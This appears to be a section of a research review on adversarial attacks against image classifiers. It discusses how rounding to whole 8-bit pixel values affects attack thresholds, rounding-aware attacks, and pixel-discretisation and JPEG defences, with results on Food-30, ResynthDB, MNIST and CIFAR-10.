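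The researchers divided the pixel values by 255 and treated the results as real numbers in their attacks. Their paper doesn't mention rounding the attacked images, so the thresholds apply to points in the continuous cube. The thresholds for images that a file can store may be higher.

A linear classifier with normally distributed weights gives a rough idea of the difference. Its shortest label-changing perturbation alters each value in proportion to that value's weight. With the ResynthDB threshold, the typical change is 0.06 levels, and almost no value changes by the half level needed to survive rounding. With the Food-30 threshold, the typical change is 0.33 levels, and about 13% of the values change by more than half a level. Rounding makes this second perturbation slightly longer, but it shifts the score only 78% as far. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes would therefore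 fail after rounding (arithmetic).

The same model gives the smallest perturbation in whole pixel levels that shifts the score as far as the reported perturbation does. The next table shows this calculation for the ResNet-50 with ordinary training. MSEs are in millionths, and the last two columns are calculated.

| Dataset and resolution | Reported MSE | Typical change per value, in grey levels | Estimated MSE with whole levels |
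|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, 64 by 64 | 13.5 | 0.94 | 14.8 |
| Food-30, 400 by 400 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| ResynthDB, 64 by 64 | 6.93 | 0.67 | 8.2 |
| ResynthDB, 400 by 400 | 0.0526 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Rounding matters most at high resolution, where the perturbations are smallest. In this model, the threshold still falls as resolution rises, but only 24-fold on ResynthDB instead of 132-fold, and 5-fold on Food-30 instead of 8-fold. So a large part of the steepest reported fall may come from changes too fine for an 8-bit file. Real networks aren't linear, though, and their sensitivity to different pixels may be more uneven than a normal distribution, which would let whole-level attacks succeed with smaller changes. Repeating the attacks with saved images would show how much of the fall remains after rounding.

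Rounding matters less for the adversarially trained networks. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the MSE threshold at 400 by 400 pixels is 56.8 millionths, or about 1.9 levels per value, so rounding noise would add only about 2% to the MSE (arithmetic).

### Does an attacker have to use whole values?

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for real-valued perturbations and then rounded the result to whole pixel values. They noted that rounding rarely affects an attack that changes every value by 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, but they couldn't ignore it because their own perturbations were much smaller. Their reported success rates therefore account for rounding.

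Many later researchers didn't round to whole pixel values. Bonnet and colleagues examined 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences in 2019 and found that 88% produced outputs that weren't digital images. Only three clearly used whole pixel values, and two of those studied physical attacks using printed patches or patterns on a screen.

Whether rounding matters depends on which part of the system the attacker can access. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes a practical system as two parts, a step that rescales whole pixel values and a network that accepts real numbers. An attacker with a private copy of the network can give it any real numbers, but fooling somebody else's system normally requires submitting an image file with whole pixel values.

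The organisers of a 2017 attack competition assumed that the attacker could choose the exact floating-point numbers entering the network. Bonnet and colleagues object that such an attacker would have no reason to keep the values between 0 and 1. Attacks that keep pixel values within the limits but don't round them to whole values therefore obey only one of the two restrictions that an image file imposes. Bonnet and colleagues also point out that a system could block most published attacks just by checking whether its input pixel values are whole.

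Some classifiers resize an image before labelling it, which produces fractional pixel values. An attacker still has to alter the file before the resizing, so they can't set those values directly.

### Attacks restricted to digital images

Bonnet and colleagues tested whether rounding prevents attacks in general or only those that don't account for it. They attacked networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared three versions of each attacked image: unrounded, rounded to the nearest levels, and rounded by a method that takes the network into account. This method rounds each value up or down, balancing the effect on the label against the size of the change.

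Rounding to the nearest level disrupted the attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18. The effect is clearest for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the same amount. Rounding removed the whole perturbation when that amount was below half a level, but above half a level it produced a full-level change in every value, which fooled the network on almost all images. Almost none of the rounded images that fooled the network had a typical change of less than one level.

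With the other rounding method, the success rates at each perturbation size were nearly the same as without rounding. They were slightly lower for the more powerful attacks but higher for the fast gradient sign method, by 10 percentage points at a typical change of 0.4 levels. On a deeper ordinary network, ResNet-50, the unrounded sign method needed a change of more than one level in every value to reach 90% success, while the rounded images exceeded 90% at a typical change of 0.5 levels. Rounding can help an attack because it can return values that hardly affect the label to their originals.

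The paper shows four photographs after both kinds of rounding. The table gives the network's label and the typical change per value in grey levels (the square root of the mean squared change).

| Original label | Ordinary ResNet-50, nearest levels | Ordinary ResNet-50, chosen levels | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, nearest levels | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, chosen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
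| Street sign | 0.23, street sign | 0.32, doormat | 7.16, street sign | 6.91, doormat |
| Baseball | 0.31, baseball | 0.51, golf ball | 9.84, baseball | 9.68, golf ball |
| Zebra | 0.33, zebra | 0.42, spiral | 9.09, spiral | 8.79, spiral |
| School bus | 0.33, school bus | 0.45, trolley | 12.06, school bus | 11.82, trolley |

For the ordinary network, the successful digital images needed changes 27% to 65% larger than those left by nearest-level rounding (arithmetic). Even so, few of their pixel values changed. Every nonzero change is at least one level, so a typical change of 0.32 levels means that at most 10% of the values differ from the original.

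In the attacks on the adversarially trained network, changes of 7 to 12 levels were too large for rounding to erase. Rounding to the nearest level still restored the original label in three of the four cases, probably because the attacks stopped just beyond the class boundary, where even a tiny rounding error can push an image back. Choosing the rounding direction prevented this without enlarging the perturbation. These four images are among the most visibly distorted in the experiment, so they don't indicate how often each outcome occurs.

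*Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, extends the method to JPEG files, which store rounded measurements of coarse and fine patterns instead of rounded pixel values. They report that their rounding adds no distortion, and conclude that having to produce a real image file is not a hard constraint on an attacker. *DMS* (2024) likewise uses the network's gradient to choose the rounding direction, instead of always rounding up, down or to the nearest level.

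These experiments don't show that rounding stops all attacks. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples among 8-bit images, and many of them differ from the original by less than one level per value on average. But if an attack program finds a fractional perturbation, that doesn't prove that an 8-bit adversarial example of the same size exists.

### Using fewer levels as a defence

If rounding to 256 levels removes changes smaller than half a level, rounding the input more coarsely might remove larger ones. Rounding the network's own weights and activations to save memory is a different technique, and *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) found that it gives no robust protection.

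*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies defences that replace each pixel with the nearest entry in a fixed list before the network receives the image. If the list contains only 0 and 1, for example, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every other value becomes 1. A black pixel then still becomes 0 after any change smaller than 0.5, but a pixel at 0.49 becomes 1 after a change of only 0.01. The defence therefore works only if few pixels lie close to a value where the rounding switches from one entry to another.

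Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white. The attacks changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 and accounted for the rounding step. Reducing the images to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39%, while its accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 99.17% to 98.76%. For an adversarially trained network, accuracy under attack rose from 92.72% to 97.32%.

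The results for CIFAR-10 were much weaker. The next table gives results for an adversarially trained network attacked with changes of up to 8 grey levels. The last column gives the calculated share of values that the attacker could push to another level, assuming the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Levels per value | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Values that can switch level |
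|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.59% | 34.30% | 6% |
| 8 | 86.51% | 46.80% | 44% |
| 16 | 87.09% | 47.11% | 94% |
| 32 | 87.20% | 47.20% | 100% |
| 256 (no extra rounding) | 87.25% | 45.50% | 100% |

The best setting gained only 1.7 percentage points. Rounding to two levels leaves the attacker few values to work with, but it can also make a perturbation much larger, because each value that switches changes the network's input by the full range from 0 to 1. If 6% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image switch, the change that reaches the network has an L2 size of about 14, compared with at most 1.7 without rounding (arithmetic).

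An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gained more under a weaker attack, which changed pixel values by up to 2 grey levels. Reducing the images to 8 levels and retraining the network on them raised its accuracy under attack from 4.20% to 28.13%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.01% to 92.27%. The protection is still far weaker than on MNIST.

### Why separated pixel values help

Chen and colleagues prove that the defence works for idealised images whose pixel values form well-separated clusters, such as one around 0 and another around 1.

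1. Suppose that each original pixel lies within 0.125 of its cluster's centre.
2. Suppose also that the two entries in the list are less than 0.0625 from the true centres, and that the attacker changes each pixel by less than 0.3125.
3. The attacked pixel is then less than 0.125 + 0.3125 + 0.0625 = 0.5 from its own entry.
4. It is more than 1 − 0.125 − 0.3125 − 0.0625 = 0.5 from the other entry, so it still rounds to its own.

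The network therefore receives the same image with and without the attack. If it labels that image correctly, no attack within the limit can succeed. But the condition applies to every pixel, and MNIST images also contain some grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes.

To measure how far real images are from this ideal, Chen and colleagues group images into equivalence classes. Two images are in the same class if rounding turns them into the same image. The network must then give them the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by moving within a class. If we count the list entries to which the attacker can move each pixel and multiply these counts across all pixels, we get the number of classes within reach.

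For the median MNIST image with two levels, an attacker can switch about 47 of the 784 pixels, which gives 2^47 reachable classes, or about 140 trillion. (The paper's text gives 47 as the number of classes, but its formula implies 2^47.) The CIFAR-10 experiment used a list of 300 colours chosen from the dataset, and the median image had about 300^276 reachable classes, a number with 684 digits.

When an attack can reach only a small number of classes, every outcome can be checked. Chen and colleagues did this for MNIST images with at most 2^25 to 2^30 reachable classes, depending on the size of the attack, by testing whether the network labelled every possible rounded image correctly. They proved that 96.43% of test images were safe from every change of up to 0.1 per value. A more complicated method from earlier work had guaranteed 94.18%.

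At 0.3 per value, the check guaranteed only 4.31% of the images, because 95.67% had too many reachable classes to examine. Accuracy under attack at that size was much higher, at 97.32%, but this measures resistance only to the particular attacks used, and others might succeed on some of the images that the check couldn't cover.

### Why CIFAR-10 is harder

The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, which form no clearly separated clusters. Rounding pixels to a short list of colours loses details that the network needs, while a long list puts neighbouring colours so close together that an attacker can easily move pixels between them. Choosing the colours to suit the dataset didn't remove this trade-off. With 300 colours, the adversarially trained network reached 46.90% accuracy under attack, about the same as with evenly spaced levels.

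A one-pixel example shows why no choice of list can solve the problem in general. The range from 0 to 1 is split into 100 equal intervals, labelled alternately "A" and "B". With 10 entries, each entry covers about 10 intervals, so about half of the labels are wrong. With 100 entries, one at the centre of each interval, every label can be right. But each interval is only 0.01 wide, so every entry is within 0.005 of a point where the label changes.

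Chen and colleagues assume that an ordinary network's decision regions are finely mixed around each image. They need this assumption because the huge number of reachable classes in CIFAR-10 doesn't by itself prove that the network mislabels one of them. A robust network could give them all the same label, and rounding would then be unnecessary. The argument therefore explains why coarse rounding rarely repairs a fragile network, but it doesn't establish a limit for all classifiers.

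Adversarially training a CIFAR-10 network on rounded images didn't make up for the missing clusters. The network's accuracy under attack approached 100% on training images but stayed below 50% on test images. The researchers suggest that training corrects the labels of the classes around the training images, while a new image is surrounded by different classes.

### A later test with JPEG compression

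Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a related defence by training and running their networks on JPEG-compressed images. On Food-30 at 400 by 400 pixels, this lowered the MSE that attacks needed for 90% success against three of the four kinds of network. For ResNet-50, the MSE fell from 1.72 to 1.21 millionths.

On ResynthDB, compression raised the threshold for all four kinds, by 8% for EfficientNet and 62-fold for the network based on CLIP (ratios calculated). This is possibly because compression removes the faint generator traces mentioned earlier, so the networks have to learn sturdier cues. The thresholds may overstate the protection if the attack didn't account for the compression step. Even the highest threshold, 3.08 millionths for the CLIP network, corresponds to a typical change of only 0.45 grey levels per value.
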